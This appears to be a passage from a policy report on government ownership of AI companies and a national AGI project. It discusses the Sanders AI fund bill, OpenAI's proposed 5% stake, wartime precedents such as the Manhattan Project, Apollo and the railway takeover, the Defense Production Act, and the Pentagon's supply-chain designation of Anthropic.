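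On 5 June President Trump told reporters that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Industry supporters of the idea had in mind a stake of 1–5%. Lichtenberg reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that same morning that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Axios stresses that the president's version was voluntary, unlike the senator's, which was compulsory.

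The administration hadn't settled what the shares would be for. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, and some Republican senators were doubtful. Trump promised to gather 12 or 15 executives to discuss the idea, but the government's dispute with Anthropic interfered with that plan.

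Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* set out how it would work:

- Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over half its stock, once. If it later issued more shares, it would hand over half of those too.
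- A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from its AI business, and the public would own half of the AI part only.
- Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
- The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought harmful.
- The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. On the senator's estimate of $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

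Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), the newspaper also reported that OpenAI wanted other American AI companies to do the same, though it was unclear whether they would agree. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculates that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The idea was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

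*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the talks were very preliminary. The government's 9.9% stake in Intel is an encouraging precedent, as the shares had risen nearly 400% in under a year. But the government got that stake under an existing law on chip subsidies, and a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

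Little seems to have come of these proposals. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that OpenAI's main rival had not discussed a government stake with the White House. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) summarises a report on the proposals that the Congressional Research Service published at the end of August. According to that summary, the Sanders bill could face constitutional challenges if it became law, and as of July nobody had released details of the president's talks with the industry.

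### Dividends and command

A stake in a company can give a government income without control, or the reverse. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26% of the business but has legal control of it (The Next Web, 2026), so the owners of the other 74% don't. A government that held 5% of OpenAI through an Alaska-style fund would receive its share of any dividends but no control. A golden share, by contrast, typically carries a veto over certain decisions and little or no income. The Trump administration already has stakes of various kinds, including golden shares, in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites.

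The Sanders bill is meant to provide both money and control, but paying out the money would probably reduce the control. Many AI companies spend their profits or don't have any, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor not to expect normal dividends for a very long time. To pay out 5% a year without them, the fund would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would fall to about 30% after ten years (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰), along with its voting power.

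Owning shares also gives a regulator a reason to be lenient. Axios calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which is already a motive to help it grow. If the commissioners held half of every leading company, they would reduce the public's dividend each time they delayed a model. But they would also be the only shareholder with half the votes at all the rivals, and could try to get every company to slow down together. Exactly half of the votes can block a proposal but can't pass one if all the other shareholders oppose it, so the commissioners would still have somewhat less control than if they directed a national project.

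Whoever holds the shares would also need supervision. When the government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor the rescue fund. Fortune (2026) found no equivalent for the government's current stakes, which White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has likened to a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund.

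We can only guess why OpenAI would offer shares. Altman says it's to give Americans a share in the gains. Some investors told Axios that it looked like public relations or a way to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

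### Public ownership after a crash

Most proposals to take shares assume that the companies will be enormously valuable. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) consider the opposite case, in which investors decide that the developers will never earn a lasting profit. They argue that this could happen because a frontier model costs a fortune to train and loses its value within months, the best models are much alike, and free ones are only a few months behind. They think the government should then nationalise the companies, because the staff would still be talented and millions of people would still want the products.

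They would split the companies in two. Research and product development would become something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development. Computing would become a regulated utility, like water or electricity, with local or regional owners. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service pay. The public labs would train fewer models, stop pursuing AGI and focus on making AI useful.

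Waiting for a crash would solve the problem of price, but taking over OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't give the government most of the chips they use. Those belong to other companies, which might be financially healthy. Researchers on civil service pay could also leave for whichever private companies survived. A collapse looked doubtful for at least Anthropic, which was heading for its first profitable quarter in the spring of 2026, with annualised revenue of nearly $47 billion. This kind of nationalisation also wouldn't be a national project in the usual sense, because the state would own the labs in order to stop racing.

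### A monopoly on the largest training runs

Some designs are meant to capture the benefits of a single project without giving it control over all AI development. In one, the project would carry out the largest runs of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It would do only the further training those jobs required. More than five private companies would adapt the models to particular uses, build products and sell access.

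Domestic teams would then not race each other to train the biggest model, and customers could still choose among several suppliers. The law would limit the project to its short list of tasks, so it couldn't use its models to lobby politicians or sway public opinion.

The list has a large gap, though, because the permitted tasks include training AI agents to do AI research, which is the use most likely to increase the project's power over everyone else. Companies might also find that they could improve a model a great deal through later training, and they would then start racing to do so. More generally, Davidson and Hadshar point out that competition forces companies to sell their best models, whereas a single project would share its models only because of a policy, which is easier to reverse.

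### A project shared with allies

Another way to limit a single project is to give other countries a part in it. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The US would make the decisions, and the allies could object or leave. Lockheed Martin led the F-35 programme with subcontractors from several countries, and allies joined in three tiers according to how much they paid. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

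The US would have reasons to agree to an allied project. Allies could share the cost, and they have things an American project needs, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines and TSMC's factories in Taiwan. China might also be less afraid of a surprise attack, since the US would find it hard to plan one in secret with half a dozen governments involved. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied project first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. A national project comes first on security. The rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield presents them as a contribution to a debate that is far from settled.

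Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and proposes giving the allies binding votes. It bases the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, even China, could buy in later. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about two and a half times the compute used to train Grok 3, unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development.

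The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone and to block any decision. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to publish its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so the US couldn't deploy a model without its allies. The other eight founders would have 15% between them. If every share carried a vote, the US and all eight together would have 67%, only just enough to pass a major decision.

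These limits would be harder to go back on than a domestic promise, because some of them are physical. Half of the chips would be outside the US, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. An American president might well refuse such terms. The author admits this about the switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owned. The author has also become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it, partly because they now think ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to be enough to make AI safe.

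## What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other state programmes show

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are much more popular models for a national AI project than Intelsat or the F-35, because each reached an extremely difficult goal in less than a decade. Private companies did much of the work in both, while the federal government set the goal and was the only buyer. But neither programme had to take over a large industry that was already selling its product to the public, and other precedents fit that situation better.

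### How Roosevelt came to back the bomb

In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably supporting research in this area. Roosevelt set up a committee, and in February 1940 the government made its first outlay of $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). University laboratories did most of the early research, mainly with money from private foundations. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's defence research, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium would be of any use in a war. The Academy's first two reports were discouraging, and the first said a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945.

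A British report that July was much more specific. The MAUD Committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the US could build a bomb and at what cost, but not to start production. A third American review agreed about the basic physics a month later, although its estimate of the uranium needed ranged from two kilograms to a hundred. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and authorised full-scale factories on 28 December. Gosling thinks the December decision was inevitable because so many smaller ones had led up to it. This resembles the step-by-step pattern that Cheng and Katzke predict for AI.

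American officials feared that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb, but they had little reliable intelligence until late in the war. The German programme had in fact foundered by mid-1942 without getting beyond the laboratory. The American project carried on anyway, and its target became Japan. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, calls this mission creep, because a bomb that began as a deterrent to Germany became one that nearly everyone involved assumed the US would use. A government that started an AI project out of fear of a Chinese one might find it just as hard to stop after learning that the Chinese one was small.

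### What the companies built

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves from September 1942, but hired companies to build and operate the plants. At Oak Ridge, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium-235 with giant magnets, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. DuPont took on the plutonium works. Because it had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, it asked for only one dollar above its costs, gave the government its patents and promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended. The factory sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took around 80% of the money, by Wellerstein's account, and the laboratory at Los Alamos only 4%.

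The Manhattan Project put everything under one direction but still pursued several methods at once. In May 1942 the scientists couldn't tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. In November Groves and his colleagues dropped one, the centrifuge, and took the other three to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. Meanwhile the laboratories competed keenly to have their own method chosen. This partly answers the worry that a merged AI project would try fewer ideas, at least if it had plenty of money.

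This approach was expensive, though. The first set of magnets at Oak Ridge shorted out because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil, and Groves had to shut them down in December 1943. The uranium plants were still in trouble the following spring, when a fifth method, thermal diffusion, helped. Bush had passed over it in 1942, and it was available only because a Navy researcher, Philip Abelson, had kept developing it outside the Manhattan Project.

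The Manhattan Project cost far more than estimated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By December 1942 Vannevar Bush was guessing $400 million, and the final cost was more than five times his guess. Secrecy hid the overruns from Congress. The early money came from Roosevelt's discretionary funds, and officials sent away members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

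### Apollo's public version

Apollo was public from the start. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. President Kennedy had asked his advisers for a goal in space that the US could reach first. A Moon landing was attractive because it would need a much larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would count for less. Companies again did most of the building. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each made a stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman made the lunar lander. Around 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak, roughly nine in ten of them outside NASA.

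| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion (1942–46) | $19.4 billion (1960–73) |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | About 130,000 | About 400,000 |
| Time from full approval to success | 2½ years | 8 years |

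The cost figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and the Manhattan Project workforce figure comes from Gosling. The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP, but Apollo took more than twice the share of the federal budget, because the government was spending about 18% of GDP in the 1960s, compared with about 40% during the war. A peacetime AI project of the same relative size would therefore stand out much more in the budget than the Manhattan Project did.

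Apollo's total cost also depends on what you include. Dreier, who compiled the spending data for the Planetary Society, puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion ($326 billion in 2024 dollars), counting related work such as the earlier Gemini flights.

### Who kept control afterwards

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own what the Manhattan Project had built. The first bill would have given the military a strong role and punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison. Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against it, President Truman withdrew his support, and a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon became law in August 1946. On 1 January 1947 the Army handed the programme to a commission of five full-time civilians.

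Civilian control was still a government monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Public Law No. 585) put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material under state control. Section 11 revoked any patent useful only for making such material or for using it in weapons, and promised just compensation. Congress didn't let companies own reactors until 1954. The American monopoly on the bomb ended sooner, in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Soviet agents had been sending information from inside the project during the war.

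NASA had the opposite problem, because politicians lost interest once success looked likely. Its funding peaked at $4.5 billion in fiscal year 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Apollo received $3.0 billion of that. NASA cancelled three planned landings for lack of money and made its last in December 1972. The agency kept its laboratories and launch sites, and the contractors moved their people to other work.

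### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the main researchers, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private, unlike those of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 no company sold atomic bombs, so Groves had none to buy out. DuPont could also accept a fee of one dollar and then leave, because plutonium was a sideline to its chemical business. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly do the same, because AI is their whole business. A commentary in the South China Morning Post makes a similar point about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI for science that President Trump launched in November 2025. It argues that the US government has gone from owning the Manhattan Project to being a "mere tenant" of the technology companies.

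Interrupting the work also does more financial damage when private money funds it. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project wouldn't have caused a stock market crash. Shares and debt finance the current AI boom, so a government that diverted the companies' chips could hurt lenders and pension funds as well as the companies. It might even have to support the industry financially while taking over its chips.

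More than a billion people now use AI, whereas the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket each had one customer, the government. A government that pooled AI chips for a national project would have to cut those users off, ration their access or keep serving them, and the last option would leave fewer chips for the project. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general-purpose capability that anyone can use and improve. But Gibbons still finds it helpful to compare AI executives to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

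Both programmes also had a clear end point. The Trinity test at 5.30 a.m. on 16 July 1945 shattered glass 125 miles away, leaving no doubt that the bomb worked. Apollo's goal was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them back. AGI has no such test, as the US-China commission's two very different definitions suggest. The Washington Examiner op-ed *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower target, AIR-10, an automated researcher that would fit ten years of AI progress into one. This is easier to test than "human-level", but someone would still have to judge how much progress ten ordinary years would have brought. Without an agreed end point, the government would have no obvious date for returning the companies' chips.

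Chessen and Martell object mainly to the secrecy. They think it would destroy public trust in AI, much as the association with weapons hurt nuclear power, an industry that by their count has caused 11 deaths in the US in 70 years. They also doubt that the US should choose to compete on building enormous infrastructure, which China is very good at. But Apollo, their preferred model, doesn't fit their proposal very well, because it had one clear goal and one buyer, while they want a programme that covers education, health care, safety research, data, energy and diplomacy. Wellerstein adds that many Americans in the 1960s saw Apollo as extravagant propaganda, so it may not be a good example of public trust either.

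### How fast a convinced government can move

A defender of the analogy can accept these differences and reply that they won't matter once the president is convinced. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the government to end up in charge "one way or another", with Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power. The history of the bomb offers some support for this. In June 1940 Bush got Roosevelt's approval for a national committee on defence research in less than ten minutes. Groves moved to buy the Tennessee site and obtained a higher priority for materials within two days of his appointment. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets.

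More than three years passed between Einstein's letter reaching Roosevelt and the approval of full-scale plants. Officials changed their minds when scientists they trusted produced an engineering estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need and when one could be ready. It's hard to think of an equivalent for AI, where the evidence is a steady stream of test results that people interpret differently. The Manhattan Project was fast mostly because it built new facilities on empty or cheaply acquired land, during a war, without telling Congress. Groves never had to take a popular product away from its owners, so we can't learn much from his record about how fast a government could do that.

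### Taking control of an industry that already exists

The closest American precedent for such a takeover is probably the railways. In December 1917, eight months after the country entered the war, loaded freight wagons were backed up for miles behind the eastern ports. President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime (in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills without such a law). The shareholders kept their companies, and the government paid them a yearly rent based on average operating income over three earlier years. A new Railroad Administration ran the lines as one system, sharing out locomotives and wagons, sending goods by the most direct route and ordering engines in standard designs.

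The congestion eased, but costs rose faster than fares and freight rates, and the government lost more than $1 billion. The railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the lines to their owners in March 1920, with stricter regulation. The state had directed a whole private industry for 26 months while continuing to serve its customers. Basing the rent on a company's average income would be awkward for AI, because a developer that had been losing money for three years would be due a negative amount, however highly investors valued it.

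The synthetic rubber programme is a better example of making rivals share their research. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's supply of natural rubber. The government paid for some fifty plants and owned them, while tyre, oil and chemical companies ran them under contract and exchanged patents and technical results. Output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The government didn't sell the plants to private companies until 1955, long after the emergency had ended.

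The rubber companies could pool their knowledge fairly easily because they had agreed on a standard recipe and mainly needed to make a lot of rubber. AI developers are still looking for better recipes, and each regards its own as the main thing it has to sell. But the rubber programme added new plants without seizing the old ones, and a government could do the same with data centres.

*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay from the Alexander Hamilton Society in favour of a national AGI consortium, uses the War Production Board of 1942 to 1945 as its main precedent. Executives from firms such as Sears and General Motors held leading positions in the war production effort, the government financed factories for contractors to run, and the companies stayed private. The essay credits the board with directing the production of about $185 billion of armaments and supplies. The carmakers'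 participation was not entirely voluntary, however, because the board stopped civilian car production in early 1942, which left the government as their main customer. A similar order to AI companies would amount to a national project without any change of ownership.

The essay's peacetime example is SEMATECH, a consortium that fourteen American chipmakers formed in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were overtaking them. The companies and the Defense Department each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The companies chose the research, and the consortium couldn't sell chips. By the early 1990s the US industry had regained its lead, and in 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996. The essay credits SEMATECH with the recovery, which is generous, since the US had also made a trade agreement with Japan to protect its chipmakers. A similar consortium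 would suit joint work on AI security or testing, but SEMATECH was far from a single project, because its members still competed in everything they sold.

Operation Warp Speed relied more on paying companies than on commanding them. From May 2020 the federal government paid for vaccine trials and factories, and bought hundreds of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The companies kept their patents. Pfizer accepted an advance order but no federal money for development, and in December 2020 its vaccine was the first to receive emergency authorisation. The Biden administration dropped the programme's name in 2021, and the health department absorbed what was left of it.

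The Washington Examiner op-ed proposes that the government treat AI developers in a similar way. Officials would set the definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, pay for a few risky projects and protect the companies from spies. The author is "certain" that this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but a vaccine programme is weak evidence for that. Warp Speed worked mainly by removing financial risk from companies that might otherwise have waited for trial results before building factories, whereas AI companies are already spending enormous sums without such a guarantee. Clinical trials also showed whether each vaccine worked, and the government could stop buying once people had their doses.

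### The programmes that people leave out

These examples are a skewed sample because advocates mostly choose programmes that worked. Wellerstein searched Google's collection of digitised books for phrases such as "a new Manhattan Project" and found that they were rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 people were calling for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. He notes that advocates seldom cite the War on Cancer as a model because cancer still kills so many people, even though that programme produced a great deal of knowledge and many cancers are now treatable.

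The US government's energy research after the oil crisis of 1973 is another example that advocates rarely mention. By 2008 it had cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo. The Congressional Research Service says most people consider it less successful than Apollo or the bomb, and suggests some reasons. Officials wanted energy to be cheap, clean and secure all at once, and private customers had to want the results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support large projects that industry wouldn't risk alone, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. AI has the same mixture of goals and private customers, so this programme may be a better guide to a civilian AI project than Apollo is. (AI does at least have customers already, which synthetic fuel never really did.)

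Other programmes didn't even get that far. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had state-backed rivals that failed. Germany and Japan both worked on atomic bombs during the war, but neither came close to building one. The Soviet Union tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, but all four test launches of its N1 rocket failed.

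## Finding the legal power to take control

President Wilson could take over the railways in 1917 because Congress had passed a law allowing it the year before. Congress has passed no such law for AI. A president who wanted to direct AI companies would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for steel, munitions, atomic weapons and foreign enemies. Some are broad enough that officials could use them to claim a lot of computing power or to hold back a model. The statutes are much less useful for taking ownership of a company or deciding what its researchers work on.

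### Priority orders and allocation

The obvious legal basis is the Defense Production Act (DPA), the law behind the "DX rating" that the US-China commission wanted for AI. Title I of the act lets the president give orders to companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers within it.

A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies issue these orders regularly, including for software, and their legality is well established. A national project could use them to get new chips from Nvidia before Meta does. It could also order cloud computing from Amazon or Microsoft, and a big enough order would push out other customers, including AI developers who rent chips from those companies.

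Allocation goes much further. The president may distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence, and may make a capable company accept a contract. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for the government, require it to take or stop a particular action, or limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use. So a president might try to make the cloud companies reserve half of their AI chips for one project. The Defense Production Act would protect the companies from damages for breaking their contracts with other customers. On paper, that would achieve most of what Berg and Ho mean by consolidating private compute, without any transfer of shares.

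Nobody knows whether the courts would let the government use the Defense Production Act's allocation power this way. The government used that power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, says it has barely been used otherwise. The president must also make a finding before controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market: that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A president could probably make that finding about AI chips without much difficulty.

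The larger obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording from Congress before they let the executive decide something of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly meant to allow some compulsion, though he thinks a demand gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. But Justice Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine doesn't belong in national security cases, and the government would surely quote him.

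### Money, voluntary agreements and an expiry date

Title III of the DPA lets the government help companies expand through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. A national project could use it to fund power equipment or chip factories. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million in Title III funding for oil refineries (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

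Congress still controls how much money the government can spend under the DPA. It has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix any one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement in a declared emergency.

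Title VII covers information and cooperation. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, in an executive order that President Trump later rescinded. Title VII also lets competitors work together under voluntary agreements that give them a defence against antitrust claims. Before allowing such agreements, the president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. President Trump made that finding for munitions on 11 June 2026 (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026).

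A similar finding for AI would let OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share security information, or perhaps plan a joint training run. This legal route suits the more or less voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner imagines, but officials couldn't force any company to sign an agreement.

The 1950 version of the DPA contained a more direct power in Title II, which let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the act's seven titles, including Title II, expire in 1953, and the other three remain.

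Most of those three will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. Congress extended the previous deadline of 30 September in a stopgap budget act that became law in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The clause that set the new date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

The Defense Production Act lapsed from October to November 2025 after Congress missed the deadline to renew it. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority ratings, though they can arguably place new orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The section on voluntary agreements is one of four exceptions to the act's expiry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense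 Production Act* (2025).

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That might not restrain a determined president much, because declaring a national emergency takes one signature. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would impose a more serious limit. The government could control the civilian distribution of a material for one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress it was essential, which is less time than Wilson's government ran the railways.

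### What the Pentagon could demand from Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in its dispute with Anthropic. It had accepted a contract that included the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company until the 27th to agree, and threatened to use the DPA if it didn't.

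Rozenshtein wrote the next day that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was asking for. The more likely demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, because the weights and abilities hadn't changed, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

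The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can overrule the refusal. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is so broad.

The more extreme demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Some agencies also think the act lets them order things a company doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and didn't.

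The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger legal case under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

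Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment, which protects people from having to express views they reject. If training a model involves editorial choices, as some lawyers argue, the government would be making Anthropic express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

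The retraining question matters more to a national project than the contract question, because the project's main purpose would be to build new models. If the DPA covers only existing products, the government could use it to get chips and current models for the project, but not to make an unwilling company develop a new model.

### The supply-chain label

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, a day before the deadline. Hegseth then dropped the idea of compelling the company and moved to cut it off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that calling Anthropic a risk contradicted the claim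 that its technology was so essential that the government had to compel access to it.

The Pentagon used two different laws for its designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. In August a federal judge in Northern California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" against the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

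On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

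On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat. The full court hadn't announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases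 since 2018.

A designation like this doesn't give the government control of anything. Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and its other customers, while the Pentagon gave up a model it had wanted on better terms. But the threat of designation could put a lot of pressure on a company that depends on defence contracts. If the ruling stands, a developer that insists on a veto over how the Pentagon uses its model risks losing all of its defence business.

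### Export controls and emergency powers

Export controls can stop a release quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States generally counts as an export too, unless the employee is a permanent resident. The department can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule, and Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Officials used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. They could also use these controls to decide which foreign researchers may work on the most advanced models.

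But export controls can only forbid things, so the Commerce Department can't use them to make a company train a model, hand over its weights or lend its chips to a rival. The controls also don't normally cover software that its owner has already published, so they are little help once a model's weights are on the internet.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring a national emergency only activates powers that other statutes reserve for emergencies. The best known of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests when a threat comes largely from abroad. A president could use it to stop a foreign fund from investing in an American developer, but not to confiscate an American company's data centre. The Supreme Court ruled that the same law didn't authorise the tariffs.

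The president's powers are broader when war threatens. The Communications Act lets the president proclaim a threat of war and take control of facilities for "wire communication", with compensation for the owners. Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph lines. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre qualifies because it is full of cables, but training a model doesn't mainly involve communicating with anyone outside.

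### Seizing a data centre

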